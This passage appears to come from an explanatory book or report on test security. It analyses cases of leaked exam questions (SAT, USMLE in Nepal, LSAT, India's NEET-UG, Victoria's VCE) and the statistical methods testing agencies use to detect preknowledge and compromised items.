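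On the simplified test, an average examinee who knows 20 questions can expect 30 right answers, which is the 86th percentile. To reach the 75th percentile, the leaked pool is enough about 90% of the time and the leaked forms only about half the time. To reach the top 1%, the leaked forms still work half the time, but the leaked pool almost never does. A leaked pool is therefore the greater danger for an exam with a moderate pass mark, and leaked forms for highly selective admissions.

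This assumes that nobody can guess which form is next. In January 2016 the informant in China sent Reuters photographs of the previous month's American SAT and said it would probably be reused three days later, and parts of it were. Customers who can predict the form can expect to know the whole test. Ding's booklet gave him partial knowledge, as a leaked pool would, because the College Board reused individual sections and passages as well as whole forms.

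A leaked form is easier to deal with than a leaked pool if the agency learns of the leak in time, because it can switch to another form. When a pool leaks, the agency may not know which items to replace or which candidates had an advantage.

The College Board has since replaced its paper forms with a digital, adaptive SAT. According to the College Board's *Providing Unmatched Flexibility, Stability, and Access*, students now get "unique, but comparable" sets of questions, and schools can choose dates within month-long testing windows. The different question sets make it harder to obtain someone's entire test in advance, but the long windows give people more time to pass questions on. In January 2026, The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* reported that what appeared to be recent digital SAT questions were on sale on Telegram and posted on websites based mainly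 in China. The College Board had been unable to stop one of these sites, bluebook.plus, which shares its name with the College Board's testing app.

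## Detecting leaked questions and those who knew them: the US medical licensing exam in Nepal

The College Board could not shut down every website that sold its questions, but a testing agency can also look for signs of leaks in its own data. People who know questions in advance get more of them right and usually answer them faster. If they have studied the same list of answers, they also repeat its errors. In January 2024 the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) programme invalidated the scores of 832 medical graduates from Nepal based on evidence of this kind.

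Doctors take the USMLE in three parts, called Steps, to qualify for a licence in the United States. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards run it. Graduates of foreign medical schools need to pass Step 1 and the clinical knowledge part of Step 2 (Step 2 CK) before they can train in an American hospital.

### An inquiry that began with tips

In a public statement on 31 January 2024, USMLE (2024) said that it regularly monitors test results for unusual patterns. But when one of the 832 sued, NBME told the court that anonymous tips had prompted the inquiry. According to NBME's account, summarised in MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*, the programme received the tips and then, in early 2023, asked NBME's data analysts to look at test centres in Jordan, Nepal and Pakistan. They found the most extreme results at Nepal's only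 centre.

The test centre in Nepal had the highest average Step 1 score of more than 400 centres worldwide in both 2021 and 2022, and the highest Step 2 CK average in 2022. Its Step 1 average in 2022 was 240, while no other centre averaged more than 227. Ranking the centres after 2021 would have shown Nepal in first place about a year before the analysts began their work.

Chance can't explain a gap of 13 points. In 2022, 662 people took Step 1 in Nepal, and if their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average was only about 0.8. However, people who test in one place may be better prepared than those who test elsewhere, for example if only a country's strongest graduates apply to work abroad. This is less likely in Nepal because the number of people taking Step 1 there grew so quickly, from 281 in 2019 to nearly three and a half times as many in 2023.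 Such growth would normally bring in weaker candidates too.

The timing of the growth was also suspicious. Candidate numbers in Nepal rose considerably in the months before the programme released new questions, and NBME inferred that people with stolen questions wanted to use them before they went out of date. An agency that changes its questions on a regular schedule can look for such a rush without analysing any answers. But it should compare the timing with that at other centres, because honest candidates also hurry to meet application deadlines.

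Investigators found posts on social media and in chat rooms suggesting that private groups were collecting and sharing large amounts of live exam material. One forum admitted only people with some connection to Nepal. Some posts advised candidates to use all the time allowed to avoid suspicion. Many candidates apparently ignored this advice, since the typical time per question in Nepal in 2022 was among the shortest at any international centre. The high scores also risked suspicion, and a candidate who already knew enough questions to pass gained nothing from them, because Step 1 had reported only a pass or a fail since January 2022.

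The USMLE programme still relies on people to report cheating. USMLE's *Exam Security & Fairness* directs them to an app that takes anonymous reports.

### Why matching mistakes are stronger evidence

NBME also looked for pairs of examinees whose answers agreed more often than chance would explain. It compared the centres in Jordan, Nepal and Pakistan and two in India with a baseline group. The share of examinees with significant agreement was substantially higher at these centres than in the baseline group. The vast majority of those with a significant number of matching *wrong* answers had tested in Nepal.

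Two well-prepared candidates will agree on most questions because both are right, so matching right answers mean little. When both are wrong, they can still choose different wrong options. Suppose two candidates miss the same 30 questions, each with four equally tempting wrong options. By chance, they would choose the same wrong option seven or eight times, and the probability of 20 or more matches is about 1 in 550,000. Studying the same list could easily explain 20 matches, because lists written from memory contain some wrong answers.

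On real exams, wrong options are not equally tempting. If half of the people who miss a question choose the same wrong option and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the chance that two of them match rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The probability of 20 or more matches among 30 shared errors is then about 1 in 5,200. The 662 people who took Step 1 in Nepal in 2022 form about 219,000 pairs. If every pair had 30 shared errors, chance alone would produce about 42 suspicious pairs at the 1/3 rate and probably none at the 1/4 rate.

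An agency therefore has to know how often honest candidates of similar ability choose each wrong option. Even then, classmates who learned from the same teacher or textbook may share misconceptions that other candidates don't have.

### What happened to the 832

NBME questioned 1,058 Step scores in total, one each for 618 people, two for 202 and all three for 12. The programme replaced each score with "Score Not Available" on the examinee's record. Intealth issues the certificate that foreign graduates need for hospital training. According to its *Statement on Invalidation of USMLE Examination Scores*, anyone who had earned the certificate with an invalidated score on Step 1 or Step 2 CK lost it. Intealth also told hospitals and medical boards, and warned that some people's visas might be affected.

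The programme wrote special rules for the group and sent them with each notice. Under those rules, it needed only "a good faith basis" for questioning a score (USMLE, 2024). An invalidated score did not necessarily mean that the examinee had cheated or known that anything was wrong. Someone might have bought live questions believing they were practice material, as some of Scoretop's subscribers said they had.

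Examinees had 15 days to choose a free retest or request reconsideration. Those who did neither could not take any Step for three years. Staff from the sponsoring organisations reviewed the requests. An examinee could appeal in writing, but would win only if the staff's decision was clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence.

Latika Giri, a doctor from Kathmandu, sued NBME on 12 February on behalf of everyone affected. MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal* reports that Giri had taken Step 1 in Nepal, Step 2 in India and Step 3 in Connecticut, and denied cheating. In its notice, NBME had cited answers improbably similar to those of people who took the same form at similar times, unusually high performance, and abnormal response times. Giri argued that NBME had violated the Civil Rights Act by discriminating against Nepali doctors, and had broken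 its own procedures by invalidating scores before people could defend themselves. Giri's lawyers added that every option would keep people out of practice for at least a year, because graduates are matched with hospitals on an annual schedule.

The docket in MaroonMed's *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners (1:24-cv-00410)* shows that Judge Christopher Cooper refused on 21 February to restore the scores while the case continued, and published his reasons two days later. His main concern was public safety, since restoring the scores might allow unqualified people to treat patients. He found nothing to suggest that NBME had looked for a problem in Nepal because of ethnicity or national origin. He wrote that NBME had "followed the trail of evidence", including tips about organised cheating in medical schools and at a test centre there.

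NBME ran the same analysis on centres in other countries, which supports Cooper's view. But the programme's public statement described a pattern "associated with Nepal", which cast suspicion on Nepali graduates whose scores the programme had never questioned.

Cooper dismissed the lawsuit on 27 January 2025, without a trial of NBME's statistical evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that Giri and a second plaintiff, Swechha Shrestha, had waived their claims by signing release forms, and that Cooper also found their discrimination claims invalid. In the original complaint, Giri had objected that anyone who wanted a retest or reconsideration had to give up the right to sue.

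Most of the examinees chose to retest, according to *Assessment Briefs* (2025), an update in the Journal of Medical Regulation. The programme gave the retests at selected centres on fixed dates, starting with Step 1 in August 2024. This left people little chance to share questions with later examinees, as with the GRE's return to paper in Asia. *Assessment Briefs* does not report how many passed. That number would have been a useful check on NBME's methods, though an imperfect one, because someone who had cheated the first time could have used the extra months to study. A committee also decided several dozen cases of suspected misconduct, far fewer than the 832 people who lost scores.

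### Comparing a person's results on two sets of questions

An examinee who knew leaked questions in advance does better on them than on questions that nobody could have leaked. An agency can therefore look for preknowledge, which a high score alone doesn't show, by comparing the examinee's results on suspect items with their results on secure ones. General ability affects both results, so the agency does not have to decide what score is too good for a graduate of a particular school or country.

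Suppose a test has 60 secure items and 40 that the agency has found on a website, all equally hard. An examinee gets 36 of the secure items right (60%) and 36 of the suspect ones (90%). Over the whole test the examinee got 72% right, so if preknowledge played no part, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

√(0.72 × 0.28 × (1/60 + 1/40)) = 0.092

The difference of 30 percentage points is about 3.3 standard errors. An honest examinee would show a difference at least this large, in this direction, about once in 1,900 tests.

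Real items differ in difficulty, so an agency would first estimate the examinee's ability, θ, from the secure items alone. It would then use the three-parameter model to calculate the examinee's probability of answering each suspect item correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of correct answers on the suspect items, which the agency would compare with the actual number. If the agency used all the items to estimate θ, the leaked ones would raise the estimate and make the examinee's success on them look less surprising.

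Response times can reveal more than the answers. An honest examinee who knows the subject may get a hard question right, but still needs time to read it and think. Suppose the examinee in the example spends 80 seconds on each secure item and 50 on each suspect one. Testing researchers usually take the logarithm of each time so that a few very long ones don't distort the average. If log times vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.082. The difference is ln(80/50) = 0.47, or about 5.8 standard errors.

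The advice in the Nepali posts would not necessarily have hidden this. If the examinee fills the time by spending longer on unfamiliar questions, the total looks normal, but the difference between known and unfamiliar questions grows. In the example, spending 50 seconds on each of the 40 known questions would leave 100 seconds for each of the others, and the difference would rise to 8.5 standard errors. To avoid detection, the examinee would have to spend extra time on the questions he or she already knew.

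Combining the two kinds of evidence makes the case much stronger, but how much stronger depends on how closely honest examinees' answers and times are related. If they were unrelated, the differences of 3.3 and 5.8 standard errors would together be a 1-in-12-billion event. But people tend to answer quickly and correctly on topics they know well. If the correlation between the two differences is 0.5, the probability is about 1 in 11 million, roughly a thousand times higher.

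All this depends on secure items. New items are the obvious choice, including the unscored ones that agencies mix into live tests, but they become less secure as soon as people start seeing them. Suppose the examinee in the example also knew 30 of the 60 "secure" items and got 90% of those right. The score on the secure set would be 75% instead of 60%, and the remaining difference between that set and the other items would be expected by chance 1 time in 33, which is too often to justify cancelling a score. If the examinee knew the whole test, like the students in Shanghai who had seen an entire SAT, the difference would disappear. The agency would then have to compare the examinee with other people or order a retest with new questions.

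### False positives across thousands of examinees

A 1-in-1,900 result is less convincing than it sounds, because agencies test many people. MDedge reports that about 46,000 medical graduates complete the USMLE each year. If they were all honest and each took one test like the one in the example, about 25 would still show a difference that large.

Suppose instead that 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them have preknowledge. Their differences vary, but average 3.3 standard errors, as in the example that used only answers. The agency can decide how unlikely a result has to be before it flags someone:

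| Chance of flagging an honest examinee | Honest examinees flagged | Examinees with preknowledge flagged | Share of flagged people who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 83 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 57 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 33 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 1 | almost none |

At the loosest threshold, each honest examinee has only a 1% chance of being flagged, yet more than half of the people flagged are honest. At the strictest, the agency flags almost no honest examinees but misses 99 of the 100 people it is looking for.

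The USMLE programme was very strict about whom it flagged. USMLE (2024) said that everyone flagged had shown irregularities expected in fewer than 1 in 100 million cases under normal testing conditions. If 46,000 people a year each take three Steps, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million would produce one mistake about every 700 years.

The estimated false-positive rate may be too low, since it depends on how the agency models honest behaviour. But even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, the programme would wrongly flag only one or two results a year, so chance can't explain many of the 1,058 invalidated scores. A more serious risk is that the model leaves out something honest candidates in Nepal had in common, such as a popular course that taught the same mistakes, which could affect many people at once. Such a strict threshold also suggests that more people had seen leaked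 questions than the 832 the programme identified.

GMAC was cautious in a different way after Scoretop, cancelling scores only when people had posted questions or written that they recognised them.

### Updating the suspicion after each answer

McLeod, Lewis and Thissen's model of preknowledge, which Sarı used to simulate leaks, can also help detect them. If someone has a chance m of knowing an item in advance, and would otherwise answer it correctly with probability P, their overall probability of a right answer is m + (1 − m) × P. Dividing this by P gives the factor by which a right answer should raise the odds that the person has a stolen list. McLeod and colleagues proposed updating those odds after every answer.

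With m = 0.8, a right answer to a hard item (P = 0.3) multiplies the odds that an examinee has the list by about 2.9. A right answer to an easy item (P = 0.9) multiplies them by only 1.1, because most honest examinees also get it right. A wrong answer multiplies them by 1 − m, or 0.2. If the agency initially assumes that 1% of examinees have the list, five right answers in a row on hard items raise the probability that an examinee has it to 66%. One wrong answer then lowers it to 28%.

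The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the agency believes that 30% of candidates at a centre have the list, the same five answers raise the probability to 99%. This is central to the discrimination claim, because an agency that started from a higher figure in Nepal would cancel scores there for answers it accepted in Connecticut. Even if the higher figure were correct for the centre as a whole, honest candidates would be more likely to lose their scores because of where they took the test. NBME denied that nationality affected its decisions. A very strict threshold that is the same for everyone also reduces the need to guess how common cheating is at each centre.

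Because the calculation runs during the test, the program could also use it to correct the ability estimate before the examinee finishes. It would replace P with m + (1 − m) × P for suspect items, so that right answers to them counted for less. But applying this correction to everyone puts honest examinees at a disadvantage, because their right answers to suspect items count for less while their wrong answers still count in full.

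In the simplified 40-item test from earlier, an average examinee has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. If 10 items are suspect, an average examinee who knows all 10 in advance can expect to score at about the 70th percentile. If the program assumes that every examinee had a 50% chance of knowing each suspect item in advance, the cheat drops to the 58th percentile, but an honest average examinee drops from the 50th to the 43rd. It would be fairer to leave the 10 items out of everyone's score. Both examinees would then score at the 50th percentile, and the standard error of the ability estimate would rise by about 15%.

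### Monitoring each question

These methods for checking individuals depend on the agency knowing which items have leaked. It can detect leaks by monitoring each item for a rise in the share of correct answers. For each item, the agency keeps a *moving window* of answers from the most recent examinees who saw it, say the last 200. Each new answer replaces the oldest, and the agency then compares the share of correct answers in the window with the earlier share. It flags the item if the difference passes a threshold.

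Suppose 60% of people normally get an item right. With a window of 200, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, taking the earlier share as exact. If the agency sets the threshold at three standard errors, it flags the item when the share passes about 70%. If a proportion k of examinees know the item and always get it right, the expected share is 0.6 + 0.4 × k. It reaches the threshold when k is 26%, at which point the window has about an even chance of triggering an alarm. The same calculation for easier and harder items gives:

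| Usual share of correct answers | Proportion who must know the item, window of 200 | Proportion who must know the item, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 6% |
| 60% | 26% | 12% |
| 90% | 64% | 28% |

Leaks of easy items are hard to detect because most people already get those items right, but for the same reason these leaks do less harm to scores. Very small leaks are undetectable at any difficulty. In the earlier example, where five people buy an item and five thousand others answer it honestly, detecting the leak would require a window of more than 13 million examinees.

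Choe, Zhang and Chang (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, improved on this kind of monitoring by also tracking how long people take to answer each item. In their simulations with a real programme's item pool, adding response times markedly improved detection and reduced false alarms.

Response times help most in detecting leaks of easy items. If 26% of examinees know an item in advance and 90% of people normally get it right, the share of correct answers rises by only 2.6 points, or 1.2 standard errors for a window of 200 examinees. Suppose those who know the item take 50 seconds instead of 80, and log times vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log time then falls by about 3.5 standard errors, enough to trigger an alarm.

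### False alarms and delay

Like a search for individual cheats, the monitor runs many tests, so some will raise false alarms. With a threshold of three standard errors, each window has about a 1 in 740 chance of a false alarm. A pool of 400 items, each with nine separate windows over 90 days, will therefore produce about five. Checking after every examinee will produce more, because each item has many more chances to cross the threshold. Raising the threshold to four standard errors makes any false alarm in the separate windows unlikely, but a leak of the 60% item then has to reach 35% of examinees, instead of 26%, to be detected.

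A change in who takes the test can also set off false alarms. If the average ability of examinees rises by 0.4 on the θ scale, the share of correct answers to an item of medium difficulty rises from about 50% to 60%. A leak to a fifth of the examinees would have the same effect. The agency can adjust for this by comparing the number of correct answers with the number the model predicts from each person's ability. But if many items leak at once, the ability estimates rise too, and the adjustment hides part of the leak. Secure items help here as well, because the agency can use them to estimate the new examinees' ability.

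How quickly the monitor reacts depends on how many people see the item. If an agency tests 200 people a day and an item has an exposure rate of 10%, 20 people see it each day. A window of 200 covers 10 days and a window of 1,000 covers 50. Cutting the exposure rate to 2% would make the item harder to steal, but the smaller window would take 50 days to fill, which is more than half the life of a pool that changes every quarter.

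Liu and colleagues' model of how leaks spread, in which λ sets the speed, gives a rough estimate of how long after a leak the alarm would come. For the item that 60% of people normally get right, with an exposure rate of 10% and λ = 0.02, the 10-day window reaches the alarm threshold about 20 days after the leak, when a third of new examinees already know the item. The 50-day window takes about 26 days. With λ = 0.1, the delays are about 8 and 13 days. In a programme that changes pools every ten days, like the one whose data Liu and colleagues analysed, even the faster alarm could come too late to be much use.

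The longer window is still useful because it can catch a leak that never reaches more than 15% of examinees, which the shorter window will usually miss. An agency could run both, but it would have more false alarms to investigate. It also has to decide what to do with an item while it investigates.

### Why worldwide monitoring could miss Nepal

Monitoring an item's results worldwide can miss a leak shared only among people in one place. The 662 people who took Step 1 in Nepal in 2022 equal about 1.4% of the 46,000 who complete the USMLE each year. If they made up that share of an item's examinees and all knew its answer from a leak, the worldwide share of correct answers would rise from 60% to about 60.6%. Detecting that rise at three standard errors would require a window of about 65,000 examinees, which is more than a year's candidates.

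The same leak would be obvious in the results from Nepal alone. If a third of the centre's candidates, about 220 people, were given the item and all of them knew it, close to 100% would answer correctly instead of 60%. If only a third of those 220 knew it, about 73% would answer correctly, which is still four standard errors above normal.

An agency that compares 400 test centres will find some with unusual results by chance, and centres also differ for legitimate reasons. It can reduce both problems by comparing each centre's results on old items with its results on new ones. Well-prepared candidates should do well on both, while those with a stolen list of items should do worse on the new ones.

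Monitoring a centre also requires answers from honest examinees for comparison, either from that centre before the leak or from other centres. If an item leaks during its trial, the agency may estimate its difficulty partly from the answers of people who already know it. The item will then seem easier than it is, and if the same proportion of later examinees know it, monitoring will not detect the leak.

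## Theft in delivery and storage: the LSAT and India's medical entrance exam

An item that no examinee has seen has an exposure rate of zero, but its writers, reviewers, translators and printers may have read it. Exposure caps limit only how often the selection program shows an item to examinees, so they don't protect against a leak from inside the agency. They also do little against an examinee with a hidden camera, who can copy everything on the screen in one sitting. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the nonprofit that runs the LSAT, ended most remote testing in 2026 partly because of this kind of cheating. In India the same year, about two million people had to retake the medical entrance exam after a leak that investigators traced to the testing agency's own experts.

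### Recording the LSAT

LSAC moved the LSAT online during the pandemic, in May 2020 for Americans and in October 2020 for candidates abroad, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* (2026). Remote examinees take the test at home while a proctor watches over the internet, so LSAC has much less control over the room than in a test centre.

Yona (2025), in *Online LSAT Testing To Shut Down in China Over Cheating Concerns*, describes organised groups in China that send people to take tests in order to memorise the questions. The groups also use advanced cameras to record tests, including the LSAT, online and in person. A recording avoids the gaps and mistakes of a list written from memory. Because the LSAT isn't adaptive, one recording captures a complete set of questions, as a photographed SAT booklet does. This includes questions that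 have not yet counted towards a score, because each LSAT has an unscored section that tries out questions for future tests, and LSAC doesn't tell examinees which section it is.

In August 2025 LSAC announced that it would temporarily suspend online testing in mainland China after the October sitting, citing "increasingly aggressive" cheating. Only about 500 of the more than 100,000 people who take the LSAT each year took it there. LSAC offered no in-person test in mainland China, so honest candidates could no longer take the LSAT there. Yona doesn't say how many questions the groups obtained or how many people bought them, so the damage to the LSAT is hard to judge.

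Suspending remote testing in one country can't contain this kind of theft, because the organisers can record sessions in other countries, and a recording is just as useful wherever the customers are.

### Back to test centres

In February 2026, LSAC's executive vice president, Susan Krinsky, announced in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that from August almost everyone would have to take the test in a centre. Remote examinees made up about 40% of test takers but the majority of score holds, in which LSAC delays a score for security reasons. If they accounted for just over half of the holds, a remote examinee was about one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone in a centre.

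That is weak evidence about the theft of questions. LSAC holds a score when something about the examinee or the score looks suspicious, and a thief who records the test but answers honestly may give it no reason to do so. Remote sessions may also lead to more holds on innocent people's scores, because a poor connection or a noise in the next room can look suspicious.

Krinsky says remote testing was a vital service during the pandemic and accepts that some people prefer it for comfort or convenience. It's also better for some disabled candidates. In LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), Jackie Kumaran, LSAC's head of LSAT operations, gives the example of someone who needs a human reader, who would disturb everyone else in a test centre. Such candidates can still test remotely, as can those in domestic sittings who live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with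 free places.

To estimate how many people the distance rule would affect, LSAC checked where its domestic examinees lived in November 2025. It found that 93% lived within an hour of a test centre and 99.7% within three hours. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the test, about 10,000 of them (39%) remotely. In a sitting of that size, the remaining 0.3% would be about 80 people. One of them could still copy a whole test with a camera, but proctors can watch 80 sessions, plus those of people with medical exceptions, much more closely than 10,000.

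The move also needed far more seats. ABA Journal reports that LSAC aimed to accommodate more than 32,000 people in August 2026, about twice as many as had used test centres the previous August. By July, registrations were up only about 5% on the year before, so the plan left plenty of spare seats, unlike ETS's abandoned redesign of the GRE.

Krinsky says testing in centres is "not a panacea". Centre staff can search people and control the computers, but they can't stop anyone remembering questions. Kaplan's employees memorised GRE questions in test centres, and the groups Yona describes had recorded in-person tests too.

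### How India's medical entrance paper leaked

India's medical entrance exam, NEET-UG, is far less exposed to theft by examinees. The National Testing Agency (NTA) gives it on paper, with the same 180 questions for everyone on the same day, so a thief could profit only by getting the questions before that day. Nearly 2.3 million candidates registered for the exam of 3 May 2026 (Ministry of Education, 2026).

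Police in the state of Rajasthan discovered that questions from NEET-UG, India's medical entrance exam, had leaked while they were investigating a "guess paper", the Indian term for a set of questions that a coaching school predicts will come up. According to Godha (2026), in *Rajasthan Police SOG Probe Leads To Scrapping Of NEET-UG Exam*, 120 of the paper's 410 questions matched the real exam, and it had circulated for nearly a month in photocopies and on WhatsApp. On the simplified test used earlier, an average examinee who had learned all 410 would have scored at about the 95th percentile.

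The NTA cancelled the exam on 12 May, and News On AIR's *NEET Exam for admission to undergraduate medical education cancelled over paper leak* (2026) reports that the government asked the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) to investigate. The NTA said that any alternative would have done "greater and more lasting damage" to public trust (The News Minute, 2026). It had no good way to save the results. The guess paper had circulated as photocopies, so there was no subscriber list, as there was for Scoretop, to show who had studied it. The NTA could have scored everyone on the other 60 questions, but this would have raised the standard error of the ability estimates by about 70% in an exam that ranks two million people. Because the matches were mainly in chemistry and biology, the remaining questions would also have been heavily weighted towards physics.

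Singh's *CBI files chargesheet in NEET leak* (2026) reports that the CBI has charged 13 people, including three subject experts the NTA had appointed. These are allegations, not court findings. According to Free Press Journal's *NEET UG 2026 Paper Leak* (2026), the experts were translating the questions, back-translating them as a check, and proofreading them. The chemistry expert allegedly copied questions onto slips of rough paper and carried them out of the NTA's confidential section, where nobody routinely searched the experts. The CBI also found gaps in the section's camera monitoring. The botany expert allegedly marked the relevant passages in school textbooks back at a hotel. The physics expert memorised questions and wrote them down later, according to the CBI's account in Careers360.

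Searches at the door might have stopped the slips of paper, but not the other two methods. Like Kaplan's employees, these experts allegedly relied on memory, but they had an advantage over any examinee because they worked with the questions for hours and knew all of them were meant for the exam.

The questions allegedly passed from the experts to coaching operators and brokers, and then to candidates. The New Indian Express's *NTA experts turned conspirators* (2026) describes files and photographs being shared on Telegram and WhatsApp several days before the exam. One of the accused allegedly handed over original school certificates and a signed blank cheque to get them.

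### The retest and its consequences

The NTA held the exam again on 21 June, the date the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, had announced (The Week, 2026). AFP's *Tight security as India holds exam retest after leak scandal* (2026) reports that the authorities deployed more than 200,000 officials and restricted Telegram. National Herald's *Re-NEET security blitz may be missing the real problem* objected that the most visible measures targeted students and exam centres, although leaks were more likely to come from the people who create and handle the papers. This criticism is only partly fair, because the NTA also kept the retest's question setters and translators under supervision at an undisclosed location until the exam was over.

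Dayal of Reuters reports that people linked more than a dozen student suicides to the cancellation, and that Pradhan resigned on 25 July after sustained protests. The next day Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a task force on exam reform under Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the technology company Infosys and architect of India's digital identity system. The Pioneer's *PM Modi announces Nandan Nilekani-led task force on exam reforms* (2026) lists a former head of the space agency, a former intelligence chief and a logistics expert among the task force's members, but describes no member as a testing specialist. The government also proposed a bill with fast-track courts for leak cases and prison terms of up to 10 years.

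Policy Circle complained in *Examination reforms must go beyond plugging paper leaks* (2026) that the announcement did not say what the task force could examine. It wanted the panel to start by finding out why earlier reforms remained unfinished. By late August the government had described a broad remit covering the conduct, security, design and governance of public exams, according to The Hitavada's *Task Force seeks suggestions on exam reforms* (2026).

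### Replacing the paper with a question bank

In The New Indian Express' *Nilekani pitches tech-driven reforms to tackle question paper leaks at Bloomberg forum* (2026), Nilekani argues that the existence of a question paper creates an economic incentive to sell it. His main proposal is to build a "massive bank of questions" and generate the paper from it at the last minute, so that there is no paper to steal beforehand. A former vice-chancellor of the University of Delhi had made a similar case in ThePrint's *A proposal for NTA* (2026), which also recommends encrypting the papers.

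The size of the bank matters most. Suppose it holds 18,000 questions, enough for 100 papers, and the NTA picks 180 at random. A translator who remembers 500 questions from the bank could give customers only about five that appear on the exam, compared with the 120 in the guess paper. Even if someone stole the whole bank, customers couldn't learn 18,000 answers. A customer who learned 2,000 would know about 20 of the questions on the exam, enough to lift an average examinee to about the 59th percentile. Much of that learning would also be ordinary revision.

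The Statesman, in a general discussion of online exams, calls the storage of question banks "the most vulnerable stage". A stolen bank could help cheats for years, whereas a stolen paper is worthless once the exam is over or the agency cancels it. Cost is another obstacle. At the American prices Gierl and Lai cite, 18,000 questions would cost $27 million to $45 million, though Indian prices are probably lower. That would be $12 to $20 for each of 2.3 million candidates if the questions lasted one year, and much less if they lasted longer.

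The NTA would also have to try the questions out, or one random paper could be harder than another. It has enough candidates to do this. If each answered 10 unscored questions, a single exam would yield about 1,300 answers to every question in the bank. But any of the roughly 1,300 people who saw a question could post it online.

Generating the exam paper at the last minute leaves thieves little time to sell it. It also prevents the people who write and translate questions from knowing which ones will appear. However, it keeps only the choice of questions secret. If the bank is small, thieves can sell all of it in advance, and buyers can study every question, as they do with a leaked item pool.

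The paper still has to reach the exam halls. After an earlier leak of school exams, a contributor to ThePrint suggested that schools use a secret code to open the paper and print it 30 minutes before the start. The contributor was unsure how this would work in remote places. If a printer or connection failed there, the exam could be delayed for everyone, because candidates who started early could help those still waiting. The Statesman warns that thieves can intercept papers sent online unless the agency encrypts and randomises them.

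Nilekani also said that AI could generate the paper on exam day. If the AI only chooses questions from the bank, it does the same job as an ordinary selection program. If it writes new ones, there is nothing to steal in advance, but nobody will have tried the questions on real candidates or measured their difficulty.

Computer-based testing would eliminate the need to print and transport papers. Before the task force existed, Business Today (2026) listed the difficulties: India would need many more computers and exam centres, poorer and rural students have less experience with computers, sudden traffic could crash the servers, and impersonators could use stolen identities or deepfakes. Nilekani also says that computerised recruitment exams must not create difficulties for rural or disadvantaged candidates (The New Indian Express, *Nandan Nilekani-led panel to submit report on exam reforms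 in December*, 2026). The task force is due to report in December 2026.

Holding the exam in several shifts, which Business Today worried would make scores hard to compare, would also let candidates leak questions to one another. If India had 200,000 secure computer seats, 2.3 million candidates would need 12 shifts, and people in the first shift could pass questions to people in the later ones. The NTA could give each shift new questions, but it would need another way to make the scores comparable, such as a secret anchor. Computer testing would reduce the risk from printers and couriers while exposing the exam to the kind of harvesting that the GRE suffered.

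### A hacker's claim in Australia

In November 2026, while final school exams were under way in the Australian state of Victoria, a hacker calling themselves DaggerElite vandalised the website of the authority that runs them. Information Age's *Hacked VCE exams allegedly sold to students* (2026) reports that the hacker claimed to have downloaded the 2026 papers through security flaws at an outside printing company and sold them to hundreds of students.

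Although the vandalism was real, the sale of exam papers was probably fake. The authority's initial investigation found no sign that anyone had accessed the papers, its printers found no unauthorised access, and the papers could not be reached through the website. No student on the main online forum for the exams confirmed buying one. Matt Warren, a cybersecurity researcher at RMIT University, called the claim a bluff and asked how anyone could sell papers to hundreds of teenagers without one of them reposting them.

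The authority continued with the exams. A hacker who had the remaining papers could have proved it by showing a few questions from an upcoming exam, as the informant in China did with the SAT. If the authority cancelled exams without such proof, anyone who could deface a website could stop a state's exams. Two years earlier, the same authority had itself leaked some questions by posting sample cover sheets online that contained them.

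### Which safeguards work against which thieves

Thieves can be examinees, *insiders* who handle questions on their way to the exam, or *intruders* who break into the agency's systems or those of its suppliers. A safeguard against one kind of thief may do nothing about another:

| Safeguard | Against examinees | Against insiders | Against intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure caps | Limit how many people see each item | No effect | No effect |
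| Rotation | Makes stolen items go out of date | Helps if staff handle one pool at a time | Helps if the agency stores pools separately |
| Test centres with searches | Stop most cameras, but not memory | No effect | No effect |
| Isolating staff until the exam ends | No effect | Stops them passing on a paper in time | No effect |
| Giving each worker only a few items | No effect | Limits what one person can leak | Limits what one stolen account can reach |
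| Encrypting stored items | No effect | Helps only against people without the key | Makes copied files useless without the key |
| Choosing items at the last minute from a large bank | Little effect after the first sitting | Makes any one leaked item unlikely to appear | Makes a stolen bank hard to learn |

Isolation suits an exam held on one day. An agency that tests all year can't keep its translators in a guarded building until the last examinee has finished, so it depends more on limiting what each of them sees. This weakens quality control, because a reviewer who sees only 20 questions can't notice that two questions in different batches are nearly the same, or that one gives away the answer to another.

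Similarly, encryption protects questions mainly while they are in storage or on the way to an exam centre, because translators and proofreaders have to be able to read them. It wouldn't have prevented what the CBI alleges in India.

Monitoring answers is also harder when an insider leaks a question before its first use, because the agency has no earlier answers for comparison. It can work around this by recording who handled each question. Suppose ten translators each work on a tenth of a paper and one sells questions. That translator's customers will do unusually well on that tenth and no better than expected on the rest. The agency can compare each candidate's results on one translator's questions with their results on the others, just as it would compare leaked items with secure ones. If many candidates from the same coaching school stand out on the same tenth, the agency also has a good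 idea of whom to investigate.

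## Retiring and replacing questions: the Duolingo English Test

An agency that discovers a leaked item can stop using it the same day, but it then needs a replacement. Many leaks go undetected, so the agency also has to decide how long to keep using an item with no known leak. Permanently removing an item from scored use is called *retirement*.

### When to retire an item

The simplest rule is to limit how many times a question is used. If one examinee in 1,000 is a thief, a question seen by 100 people has about a 10% chance of having reached a thief. After 1,000 people have seen it, the chance is 63%. Zara points out that some questions are easier to remember and describe than others. An agency might therefore set a lower limit for a striking photograph than for a routine vocabulary question.

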